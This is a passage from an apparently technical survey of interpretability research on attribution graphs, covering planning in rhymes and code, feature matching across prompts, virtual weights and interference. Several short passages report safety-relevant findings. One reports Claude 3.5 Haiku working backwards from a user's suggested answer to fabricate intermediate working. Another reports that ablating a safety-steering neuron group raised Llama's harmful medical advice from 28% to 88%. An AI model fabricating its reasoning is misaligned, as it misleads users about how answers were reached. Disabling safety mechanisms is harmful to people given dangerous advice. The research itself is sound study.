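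In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same carrot line to a smaller model, the instruction-tuned version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for groups of features that promote a later word. Suppressing a group also had to change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the output. No group met all these conditions. Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last step, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab", so the model seems to have improvised.

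The criteria require a feature that promotes a specific word. A model that prepared only a sound, such as "-abit", would not meet them, so the result is stronger evidence against planning a specific word than against preparation of any kind.

**Choosing between "a" and "an".** In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) started with a much easier task. They had five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, continue sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" only if the model already represents "accountant" as the word to follow. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct.

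In the graphs, features for "accountant" activated features for the article "an". Setting these planning features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five on sentences the model had got wrong made it much more likely. Multiplying random features didn't help. The interventions had almost no effect on sentences that called for "a", probably because "a" is the default and needs no plan. To check whether "accountant" features promote "an" directly, the researchers froze all the other features. The effects became much weaker, so the intermediate step seems to matter.

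This is planning only one word ahead. To test planning over a longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen used couplets, with 985 first lines on 43 topics. The largest model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Its graphs usually showed a different mechanism from the one in Claude. The model started the second line with little sign of a plan. Towards the end, features for "near the end of a line" made it attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to rhyme with.

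To test for planning directly, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for another sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning by the definition above. The researchers next removed the last word from these lines and tested whether the remaining words suited the new rhyme. With the steering still on, the model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after a line written under steering than after the original line, so there was little evidence that it had written the line to lead up to that rhyme. Some graphs for the 14-billion-parameter model did contain features for a specific word shortly before it appeared, such as "night" just before "in the night", which may be a short-range form of planning.

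Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, got a positive result with a simpler method that does not use transcoders. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average activation over lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference at a single token of a new first line. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B follows "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

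This intervention worked in every model when applied to the last word of the first line, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymes. I don't think this alone shows planning, because a model that improvised every rhyme could also pass the test. The model has to rhyme with the first line's last word, so changing that word's representation may only change which sound the model finds when it reaches the end of the second line and looks back, as the Qwen-3 models do.

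To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues gave each model the second lines it had written, without the first line or the final word, and asked it to fill in the ending. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. The researchers conclude that backward planning is universal and begins at 1 billion parameters.

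Like Maar and colleagues, Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3, but they found little backward planning in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The disagreement is partly about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues compare a line's rhyme with the rate for unrelated rhymes, so any preparation counts, including a phrase that sets up the last word immediately before it. Subject matter might also contribute, because first lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about the same few things, and a second line on that theme would make "-ight" words more likely without any plan for the sound. The steering vectors are averages over such lines, so they could carry some of the theme too. A test with rhyme families balanced for topic would help to settle this.

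The line break was central to the original finding about where the plan is, and here the open models mostly differ from Claude. Maar and colleagues could clearly steer the rhyme from the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, they traced part of the mechanism to two attention heads that read from the end of the first line. Transferring only these heads' steered activations recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples.

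Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the line break more thoroughly in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, he injected a feature for a new rhyme word at the line break and had the model write the whole next line. With one of the transcoders for the smallest Gemma 2 model, the injected word became the *first* word of the line in 703 of 720 samples while the rhyme at the end stayed the same, so the intervention changed the next word but not the plan.

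Jacopin selected those features by the words they promote, not by tracing a graph, so they were not a fair match for Claude's. He therefore also ran the test that needs no features. He wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme for the fourth. He then copied the smallest Gemma 2 model's complete state at the following line break, at every layer, from one poem to the other. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the transfer, a difference that could easily be chance. The model normally rhymed in 357 of those lines, so if the line break had carried the whole rhyme, the other poem's rhyme should have appeared in hundreds of them.

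This is good evidence that the line break does not carry the rhyme in that model. The model could still be preparing the rhyme, because the last word of the third line was unchanged and later positions could still get the sound from there. That would fit Maar and colleagues' finding that steering the last word works in models where steering the line break doesn't.

Jacopin's results also give a reason for caution when comparing models. Under the same procedure, the strength of the best steering effect varied by more than six orders of magnitude and depended more on the transcoder than on the model. In one case, injecting a different feature changed the effect about 10,000-fold. Differences between transcoders may therefore partly explain a failure to find planning in a small model, or an apparent improvement with model size.

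**Planning in code.** Nainani and colleagues applied their criteria to 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 had solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the other 36. One task was to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python writes as index 1. Features promoting that "1" were active before the model wrote the comma leading up to it, and suppressing them made the model close the bracket early and fail the task.

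The version of the model without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. This suggests that instruction tuning improves planning, though there were few tasks. The classification of the tasks is also questionable, because a strong enough intervention can change the program for reasons unrelated to a plan. In one of the planning cases, the earliest feature was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the task description. The researchers excluded cases where the output became nonsense, but a strong intervention could also produce a coherent wrong program.

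### Where the two cases stand

The table sorts these results into the five scopes. Each entry names its model, because results from Gemma or Qwen can make a claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku more or less plausible but don't show that it holds for more of Haiku's inputs.

| Scope | Combining two facts | Planning a rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| The replacement model on this prompt | Claude 3.5 Haiku: the Dallas graph has a path through Texas and a direct path | Claude 3.5 Haiku: "rabbit" features on the line break lead to the last word |
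| The model itself on this prompt | Claude 3.5 Haiku: good evidence for the path through Texas, none for how much the shortcut contributes | Claude 3.5 Haiku: good evidence for the plan and its effect on the words in between |
| A stated prompt family | Gemma 2 (2B): bridge features grouped in 97 of 100 questions about capitals, with a causal check | Claude 3.5 Haiku: planned words found in about half of the poems, and injected words effective in 70% of cases. Qwen-3: forward planning in couplets, little backward planning |
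| The inputs met in use | Not tested | Not tested |
| Every possible input | "Whenever a model knows both facts, it combines them" is false for several models | "Models plan rhymes at the line break" is false for Gemma 2 (2B). For Claude 3.5 Haiku, half of the poems are unexplained |

The newer datasets don't belong in the fourth row, despite their size. Patel and colleagues wrote their questions to require a bridge, Hanna and Ameisen had a Qwen model write the 985 first lines, and Maar and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write theirs. The rates apply to prompts produced in those ways, not to the questions people ask or the poems they request.

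## Extending an explanation to a family of prompts

Researchers usually pick a prompt because it looks interesting, explain it, and then ask how far the explanation extends. A claim about a prompt family needs a different order of work, because the evidence for it is how often the explanation is right on prompts that played no part in producing it. The procedure has seven steps:

1. State the family, for example every sentence of the form "The capital of the state containing ___ is", filled in with a US city of more than 50,000 people. If the claim covers only questions the model answers correctly, that condition is part of the definition.
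2. Draw prompts from the family by a fixed rule, such as at random, and set some of them aside.
3. Compute a graph for each of the others, with the same transcoder and pruning thresholds throughout.
4. Match the graphs by deciding which nodes in different graphs count as the same step.
5. Describe the mechanism the graphs have in common, precisely enough that another graph could contradict it.
6. Predict what graphs and interventions will show on the prompts set aside, then check.
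7. Count the failures and report them with the successes.

Suppose someone tests an explanation on 100 held-out prompts. The predicted mechanism appears in 60 of the graphs, another route to the answer appears in 10, and the remaining 30 are unreadable because they lead mostly to error nodes. The explanation was confirmed on 60 of the 100 prompts, and the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Dropping the unreadable graphs would raise the figure to 60 of 70, but that assumes those prompts work like the others, and they may be unreadable because the model handles them differently. With current methods, the share of unreadable graphs can be large.

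Matching the graphs is the hardest step.

### One step, many features

Ameisen and colleagues found no single feature active on all twelve of their "during" prompts. Someone matching those graphs node by node would conclude that the prompts share no step that promotes "during", although the model may well do the same thing each time.

Pruning can hide a match too. In another of Anthropic's case studies, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 stayed in all three graphs after pruning. The other 10 fell below the pruning threshold in at least one language, so comparing only the pruned graphs would have missed half of the overlap. Researchers can easily avoid this by looking up a feature's activation on a prompt even if the graph omits the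 feature.

Feature splitting is a harder problem. As a dictionary grows, several narrower features tend to replace one general feature. A small dictionary might have a single feature that promotes "during", while a larger one has separate features for "during" before wars, meals and historical periods.

Suppose training splits a feature into five equally common versions, and exactly one of them is active whenever the model takes the step. The probability that two randomly chosen prompts activate the same version is 1/5. For three prompts it is 1/25, and for twelve it is 1 in 5¹¹, or about 1 in 49 million, so twelve prompts that involve the same step would almost never share a feature for it. Real features overlap more, because several can be active at once, but the probability still falls quickly as the family grows.

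A larger dictionary usually leaves less of each graph unexplained, but it can also make the graphs harder to combine. Anthropic's researchers therefore treat the overlap they find between prompts as a lower bound on how far a mechanism generalizes.

Birardi and Paulo (2026) measured the overlap for two-step factual questions in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. One set of questions asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, with one city for each of the 50 states. On average, the feature sets for two states shared 46.5% of their combined features. For questions about the painters of famous pictures, the figure was 28.6%.

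For the state questions, the overlap was 54% in the early layers and 29% in the late ones. Much of the early overlap is probably uninformative, because the questions share most of their words and early features mostly respond to particular words.

Birardi and Paulo had started with a single pair, the Dallas question and the same question about Oakland. The two graphs shared 148 features, while 55 appeared only in the Dallas graph and 62 only in the Oakland one, an overlap of 56%. This pair turned out to be more alike than about 93% of the pairs of states. Nobody had chosen it to mislead, but people tend to publish and build on examples that came out clearly, and such examples are a poor guide to the rest of the family.

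A feature that appears in two graphs may have a different role in each. Of the features shared by two state graphs, 77% fell into the same group in both. Another 16% changed groups, usually in a way that suited the question, for example from "say Austin" in the Dallas graph to "say Sacramento" in the Oakland graph. A feature that does both probably promotes capitals, or answers in general, and got its specific names because the method labelled it on one question at a time. Matching features across graphs can therefore also correct their labels.

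### What grouping repairs and what it lets in

Researchers usually handle split features by grouping them into supernodes. If they put the various "during" features into one supernode, all twelve graphs can contain a "say 'during'" step, whichever features supply it. The claim about the family is then that, on every prompt, at least one feature in the supernode is active and has the predicted effect.

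Grouping features carries a risk, because a researcher can choose groups that make almost any set of graphs agree. Ameisen and colleagues group features by the contexts in which they are active, the tokens they promote, or their edges, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. Their "Michael Jordan" supernode includes features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name.

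Choosing a new rule for grouping features on each prompt is reasonable when the aim is to explain one prompt, since only a feature's role on that prompt matters. Across a family of prompts, it is close to circular, because someone who expects to find a "Michael Jordan" step and can change the rule each time will probably find one on every prompt. To avoid this, researchers have to fix the grouping rule before they look at the prompts they set aside for testing.

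Doing this by hand is also slow. Annotating 200 graphs at one to two hours each takes 200 to 400 hours. Three papers from 2026 automate the work, each with its own definition of feature similarity.

### Probe prompts

We can't tell from one prompt whether a feature active on the final "is" of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" detects that word or prepares the answer. Birardi and Paulo therefore have a language model write about five short probe prompts that keep the style of the original and vary its concepts. One feature in layer 20 looked like a detector for "is" on the Dallas prompt. On the probes it was most active on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before "capital", so its role is to promote "capital".

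Their program records where each feature is most active on each probe and then applies fixed rules:

- A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes is a detector for that word.
- A feature that peaks on function words such as "is" and "the", in layer 7 or later, is an output feature. The program names it after a content word up to seven tokens away.
- A feature with diffuse activity across the probe represents a relation.
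- Most of the remaining features represent broader concepts.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Because a program groups them by rule, anyone can check why a feature ended up where it did, which is an advantage over human judgment. But the rules have their own biases. The program uses a list of 87 English function words, and its groups for a French prompt made no sense until the researchers added French ones. Comparing English and French with the original list would have shown a difference caused by the list rather than the model.

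To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to replace one state's answer with another's. They suppressed the groups from the source state's graph, amplified those from the target state's graph, and checked whether the target's capital appeared in the output. Attention ran normally during these interventions. The groups fell into three types: the input (the city), the intermediate step (the state) and the answer (the capital). They tried every combination of the three types, and repeated the experiment with questions about fictional characters, products and paintings.

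| Questions | Pairs | All three types, fixed strength | Intermediate step only, fixed strength | Best settings for each pair | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City → state → capital | 2,450 | 31.4% | 24.1% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Character → book → author | 90 | 6.7% | 63.3% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Product → company → founder | 132 | 23.5% | 9.1% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painting → painter → first name | 90 | 4.4% | 1.1% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

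The headline result of 72.8% for the states is based on the most successful of seven combinations for each pair, with a further search for a better strength where none worked. With one combination for all pairs, the best result was 43.6%. The random features matched the chosen ones in number and layer, and their score of 0.7% is the best of three draws with the same search over strengths. They had fewer attempts than the chosen features, but that can't explain a gap of this size. The paper also gives an average of 4.6% for single random draws on the states, which is hard to reconcile with 0.7% for the best of three, but both figures are far below 72.8%. Another control used the most influential features in each graph, regardless of group, and succeeded for 4.2% of the state pairs.

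So the groups contain information that influence scores don't, but they don't necessarily reveal how the model reaches its answer. Amplifying features that promote "Austin" may produce "Austin" regardless of how the model normally arrives at it. Changing only the state is more informative because the model then has to find the new capital itself, as it did in the experiment that replaced Texas with California in Claude. This worked for about a quarter of the state pairs, most of the books, and almost none of the paintings. Some failures occurred because the amplification was so strong that it garbled the output, so a failed exchange doesn't show that the model skips the intermediate step. Still, the evidence that Gemma 2 takes this step is much stronger for some questions than for others.

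Random features removed the original answer for 83% of the state pairs, compared with 93% for the chosen features. For the books, random features removed it more often than the chosen features did. Removing an answer through an intervention is therefore weak evidence that the researchers have found the mechanism behind it.

Some failures show where a label was wrong. An attempt to replace Vermont with Kansas produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas but not its capital. The features labelled "Kansas" apparently represented cities in Kansas more than the state itself, a distinction the probes had not revealed.

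Birardi and Paulo could compare their automatic groups with a person's for only one graph, the Dallas one. Amplifying the automatic groups changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states. Amplifying the person's groups did so for 38, and for none when their labels were shuffled. Each intervention amplified about 97 features with the automatic groups but only 4 with the person's. The person had evidently picked the features that mattered most, while the automatic groups included many that may have added little.

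An earlier version of this experiment had a flawed control. The most influential features had inherited the program's labels, which let the search pick useful subsets, so they seemed to work for up to 82% of the states, nearly as well as the groups. Without the labels, they worked for at most 12%.

### Causes and effects

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by what activates them and what they promote. They calculate two lists of numbers for every neuron on every prompt: the share of the neuron's activation that traces back to each token of the prompt, and the neuron's contribution to each likely next token. Together the lists are the neuron's attribution profile.

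To compare two neurons on a prompt, let a be the cosine similarity of their input lists and c that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. Their similarity is the harmonic mean of the two:

s = 2ac / (a + c)

If a is 0.9 and c is 0.1, s is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. So two neurons count as similar only if they agree on both lists. If both respond to "Dallas" but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, c is zero and so is s. If opposing neurons were in the same group, their effects would partly cancel when an intervention tested that group. When Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons for questions about state capitals into 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with about 10% under a standard clustering method.

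The method averages s over all prompts where both neurons appear in the graph, so it can group neurons across a whole dataset. But two neurons that never appear together get a similarity of zero, even if they do the same job on different prompts, as split features can. Clustering might still group them if both are similar to a third neuron. The average also ignores the number of prompts, so a similarity measured on one prompt counts as much as one averaged over a hundred.

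The researchers choose the number of groups by hand, and no number clearly fits the data best. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well separated the groups are, the 64 groups scored 0.19 and a division into 16 groups scored 0.07. The number of steps in the final graph therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice.

A language model then describes each group. A second model uses the description to predict the group's attribution profile, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Arora and colleagues compared the first model's descriptions with an expert's on eight hand-made groups from the Dallas question. With the best of 20 attempts at each description, the first model averaged 0.77 for the inputs, against the expert's 0.78, and 0.81 for the outputs, clearly better than the expert's 0.65.

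Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give harmful medical advice, along with about 150 rewordings of it. These prompts make a useful family because the requests are similar, but their success rates ranged from 0% to 88.5% in an earlier study.

The researchers sorted the neurons into 20 groups, one of which seemed to steer replies towards safety. Switching that group off raised the rate of harmful advice on the original prompt from 28% to 88%, although about a fifth of the replies were then incoherent. Across the rewordings of the prompt, the model gave harmful advice less often when the group's contribution was larger. The correlation was −0.70, so the group's contribution accounts for about half of the variation in the rate of harmful advice.

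This is a better kind of evidence about a family than a list of similar graphs, because it links a difference inside the model to a difference in behaviour. But the researchers had formed the groups from the same rewordings and were reporting the most effective of the 20. The group's ability to predict the result of a new rewording is untested.

### Descriptions alone

Patel and colleagues use the simplest approach, which found a supernode for the state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. GPT-5 mini describes each feature using five texts that strongly activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into groups, assigns the rest in batches, and cleans up the result. The grouping ignores each feature's layer, token, and connections to other features. Processing a heavily pruned graph this way costs about 5 cents, so a thousand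 would cost about $50. Doing the same work by hand would take a researcher one or two thousand hours.

On 15 graphs that people had annotated, the automatic groups were at least as coherent as the human ones. A language model was given a description of a group and ten features, one of which belonged to the group. It picked the right feature 93% of the time for automatic groups and 67% for human groups, compared with 10% for guessing. Human groups may score lower partly because people sort features by their role on the prompt, and features with the same role can be about quite different things.

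A group can score well on such tests without explaining anything, because the score measures only whether its members belong together. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems, a task for which earlier work had found separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. Of the 1,885 groups in the resulting graphs, only 12 had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Nearly all the others had names like "digit tokens" or "say a number". Yet on a sample of these graphs, the language model picked the right feature 87% of the time.

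Once groups have names, comparing graphs means comparing words. The researchers searched the group names for the expected state or country, but a search for "Portugal" missed "Portuguese", and another wrongly matched "University" to "University of Budapest". They corrected such mistakes by hand, which is feasible for 100 graphs but not for 100,000.

When annotating graphs takes little effort, researchers can also search for mechanisms nobody has thought of. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages that Gemma 2 continued correctly, but with no more than 80% confidence. They annotated a graph for each passage and had GPT-5.4 rate the graphs for signs of hidden intermediate steps, competing answers and other unexpected structure. People then read the 10 graphs left after this screening and found two of them interesting.

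In one graph, the model continued the passage "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that it was planning ahead. A simpler explanation is that "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so river features would help to predict the next word. In the other graph, the model was completing the name of an Academy Award, and groups for several award categories were active at once.

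This search found interesting mechanisms in two of 1,000 prompts, but more of the prompts may have them. People read only the 10 graphs that the rating model selected, so nobody knows whether the others contain interesting mechanisms. The model also rated the group names, and if those are as vague as the ones for addition, it could rate even a very unusual mechanism as ordinary.

### Averages over many graphs

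Researchers can also average over graphs instead of matching them one by one. In their study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses harmful requests, Anthropic's researchers averaged the influence of features over 200 such requests. Averaging works well for finding what the requests have in common. Haiku has general features for harmful requests, which collect input from many features for particular kinds of harm, and these general features should stand out in the average.

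Averaging influence across prompts can hide features that matter on only a few of them. Suppose a feature for one rare kind of harm has an influence of 0.4 on 5 of the 200 requests and none on the others. Its average is 0.4 × 5/200 = 0.01. A feature that responds to any conversation with a user, and has an influence of 0.05 every time, has an average five times as high. Someone who kept only the features with the highest averages would discard the one that mattered most on those five requests, which they would need if they were looking for a rare way for refusal to fail.

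An average can also describe a mechanism that no prompt uses. If half the prompts depend on feature A and the other half on feature B, each with an influence of 0.8, both features average 0.4, and the model appears to combine them on every prompt. The clusters that Franco and colleagues found among the Mary-and-John sentences show that averaging over different mechanisms is a real risk.

Clustering the graphs before averaging them reduces the problem. Reporting how many prompts each feature appeared on and how much its influence varied also helps. An average over graphs should also be checked by resampling, just like a circuit for a whole task. If the most influential features change when another 200 requests replace the first 200, the average describes the sample better than the family.

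### Predicting new prompts

Few of these studies set prompts aside in the way the sixth step describes. Birardi and Paulo froze their rules before the full set of experiments and applied them unchanged to books, products and paintings. This was a fair test of the rules, but each exchange used features from the graphs of both questions involved. One could test a family-wide mechanism by deriving it from 40 states and predicting the results for the other 10.

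The test of the 100 questions about capitals comes closer to explaining a family of prompts. Patel and colleagues took their hypothesis, that the model first retrieves the state or country, from earlier work on the Dallas question in other models, so they could look for that step in every graph and count the exceptions. They also checked the exceptions by hand, which kept them from counting labelling errors as failures of the mechanism.

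Some predictions can be tested without new graphs. In one of Anthropic's case studies, a user gives Claude 3.5 Haiku a maths problem that it can't compute and suggests an answer. The graph indicates motivated reasoning, in which the model works backwards from the suggestion to pick an intermediate value that will lead to it. If so, changing the suggestion should change the intermediate value, whereas a model that actually calculated the value would write the same one each time. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the intermediate value changed as predicted.

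Such a test needs only the model's written answers, so researchers could repeat it on thousands of problems and report how often the prediction fails. If the prediction held, that would show that the written working depends on the suggestion, but not that the model follows the same internal steps every time. Researchers can use the graph to come up with the experiment, then check the steps with a smaller sample of graphs and interventions.

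Testing prompts just outside the family is also useful. In every Mary-and-John sentence that Wang and colleagues used, exactly one name occurs twice, and the mechanism they describe works by detecting the repeated name. If both names occur twice, that description doesn't determine an answer. If the model still gives the right name a higher probability, it must be using some other cue, and it may have been using that cue in the original sentences too.

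## Finding connections that hold across prompts

Each prompt needs a new graph, but the transcoder's encoder and decoder vectors stay the same across prompts. Researchers can therefore try to read the connections between features directly from these vectors instead of collecting graphs and matching them. A global weight is a measure of a connection that doesn't come from any single prompt.

### Virtual weights

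Some of the direct routes from a source feature s to a target feature t pass through attention heads, so their weights change with the attention pattern. The others stay in the residual stream. Keeping only the routes that stay in the residual stream gives

V(s→t) = ( sum over ℓ of dₛ(ℓ) ) · eₜ

Here dₛ(ℓ) is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ, eₜ is the target's encoder vector, and the sum runs from the source's layer to the layer just before the target's. Ameisen and colleagues call V(s→t) a virtual weight.

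Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and the source wrote (0.5, 0.2) in one layer and (0.3, −0.4) in the next. The decoders sum to (0.8, −0.2). If the target's encoder is (1.0, 0.5), the virtual weight is 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. Whenever the source's activation is 2.0, it adds 1.4 to the target's pre-activation at the same token, ignoring normalization. This holds on any prompt, so virtual weights are an attractive basis for general claims.

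### Interference

Every pair of features in different layers has a virtual weight, although most pairs are unrelated. Because of superposition, features lie along overlapping directions, so each feature's decoders overlap slightly with the encoders of many unrelated features. The weights this overlap produces are interference.

A rough calculation shows why interference is a problem. Suppose a million unrelated features write in random directions in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, and all vectors have length 1. The typical weight between one of them and a given target is about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, but around 1,400 of the million weights will have a magnitude above 0.05 by chance. If the target also has a genuine connection with a weight of 0.05, sorting its connections by magnitude will put about 1,400 meaningless ones ahead of it.

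Interference can be large without affecting the model. If two features are never active together, a positive weight between them has no effect, because the source contributes nothing when it is off, and the target stays below its threshold even when the source is on. A negative weight may matter, since it may be what keeps the target off.

In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues saw the effect in a feature that promotes the names of games. Some of its largest virtual weights made sense, such as a connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee, but many of the others were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

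Real connections and interference can also be the same size. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and recover them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, so connections between different features are interference. In two networks trained from different random starting points, each feature's connection to itself was clearly positive, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two. In a more complicated version, the genuine and interference weights overlapped so much in size that no cut-off could separate them.

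The note is informal, and its authors ask readers to have low confidence in it. They say they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference. A graph of one prompt leaves out most interference because it excludes every feature that is inactive on that prompt.

### Weighting connections by use

To filter out interference, researchers can check which features are active together in a large sample of text. Ameisen and colleagues use two measures. The first is expected residual attribution (ERA):

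ERA(s→t) = E[ 1(aₜ > 0) × aₛ ] × V(s→t)

E stands for the average over all tokens in the sample, and 1(aₜ > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average contribution the source makes to the target while the target is on. The second measure, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

TWERA(s→t) = ( E[ aₜ × aₛ ] / E[ aₜ ] ) × V(s→t)

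Suppose a sample has 1,000 tokens and the target T is active on ten of them, with an activation of 4 on five tokens and 1 on the other five. T has five possible sources:

| Source | Virtual weight | When the source is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | Activation of 2 on the five tokens where T is strong | 0.005 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | Activation of 2 on the five tokens where T is weak | 0.005 | 0.2 |
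| C | 3.0 | Never when T is active | 0 | 0 |
| D | −3.0 | On 50 other tokens, where it keeps T off | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.05 | Activation of 20 on all ten tokens | 0.01 | 1.0 |

Both measures remove C, which has the largest positive weight but no effect in the sample. ERA ranks A and B equally. TWERA ranks A higher, which is useful because Ameisen and colleagues find that features often activate weakly on unrelated things. For the game feature, many more of the top connections were interpretable when sorted by TWERA, and the sensible ones from the original list remained.

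Source E shows a drawback of both measures. It ranks first even though its virtual weight is a tenth of A's, only because it is strongly active at the right times. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which an extremely small virtual weight had a high TWERA. The ranking therefore depends much more on which features tend to occur together than on the connections themselves.

The larger drawback is that TWERA depends on the sample, whereas the virtual weight from C to T is the same on every prompt. The TWERA of zero describes only the 1,000 tokens sampled. If the sample had included a text on which both features were active, C's TWERA could have been large, even with the same model. So TWERA supports claims about inputs that resemble the sample. An unusual prompt could still activate C, and C would then push T up by three times its activation.

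Neither measure detects source D's effect on the model. D keeps T off on 50 tokens, and because T is off on all of them, both measures are zero, as they are for C. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a likely example from a real model. If the features for familiar names always suppressed them completely, TWERA would show no connection between the two, even though that connection is why the model answers.

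All these measures also leave out connections that pass through attention. Researchers could calculate a separate virtual weight for each attention head by multiplying the source's decoders by the head's matrix before taking the dot product. But they would still need to know when each head attends from one position to the other, and the calculation wouldn't cover routes through several heads in a row.

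### Two-digit addition

Another way to reduce interference is to study a task so narrow that few features are involved. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99. They kept the features active on at least ten of these prompts and examined the plain virtual weights between them.

For each feature, they drew a 100-by-100 grid in which each square shows how active the feature was on one problem. A feature that responds to the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to the last digits of both numbers appears as a regular pattern of dots. The grid records the feature's activity on all of these prompts, so nobody has to guess its behavior on them from examples.

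Some of the features respond to one of the two numbers, for example to any number ending in 9. Others respond to a combination, such as a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues call these lookup-table features because they resemble entries in an addition table. A third type responds to a property of the sum, such as ending in 5 or being close to 92.

The lookup-table features are there for a mathematical reason. Suppose a feature received its input directly from the two numbers, so that its pre-activation f was one contribution from the first number plus one from the second. Then

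f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be above its threshold for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But then it would also be above its threshold for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, and neither of those is 5. A general sum feature therefore needs an intermediate step, and the lookup-table features provide it.

The virtual weights showed how the types connect. Features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features that promote numbers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, some roughly and some more precisely, as in the graph of 36 + 59. One estimate there is near 92, and the closest number ending in 5 is 95. When the researchers inhibited the "6 + 9" features on this problem, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, as expected if only the size estimate remained. Almost no feature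 represents the complete answer until the last layers.

This result is more general than the graph of 36 + 59 because most of the connections make sense across the whole set of problems. The approach worked partly because the domain is small. In the 18-layer model, the 2,931 features that are prominent on these problems form at most about 4 million pairs, while the 10 million features in that model's largest cross-layer transcoder form about 50 trillion. Addition also suits virtual weights because much of the computation happens at the equals sign, after attention has brought the two numbers there.

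The findings still cover only these 10,000 prompts, in this exact format. The connections make sense, but they have not yet been tested as an explanation of each answer. A stronger test would be to compute all 10,000 answers from the circuit and count how often they differ from the model's.

Ameisen and colleagues also used the complete grids to check how well they could label features the usual way, by reading texts on which a feature is active. They made numerous mistakes, such as taking a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5, because numbers ending in 5 came right after the places where it was active. Both labels fit those texts, and only a problem like 7 + 8 can distinguish them. They also had trouble distinguishing rough estimates of different precision, and telling whether a feature was limited to certain numbers or those numbers were just common in the data.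 Most domains have no grid that would reveal such mistakes. The researchers expect the problem to be much worse for refusal features, which come in many kinds that differ in subtle ways.

They did find one clear global structure related to refusal, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's general "harmful request" features receive input from features for specific kinds of harm. This structure goes beyond any single refused request, and it suggests a useful check for kinds of harm that lack such a connection. But nobody can list every harmful request, and a missing connection could mean a gap in the model's refusals, a route through attention, or a category with no feature of its own.

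### How much of a model is interference?

Ameisen and colleagues found global connections difficult to understand for most features. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) therefore studied a model small enough for them to measure what individual virtual weights do. It has one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They wrote out every connection among its tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, which gave 331 million virtual weights.

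One of these weights is harmful. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", with "E". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to an output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model can still predict "E" because other paths have a larger combined effect.

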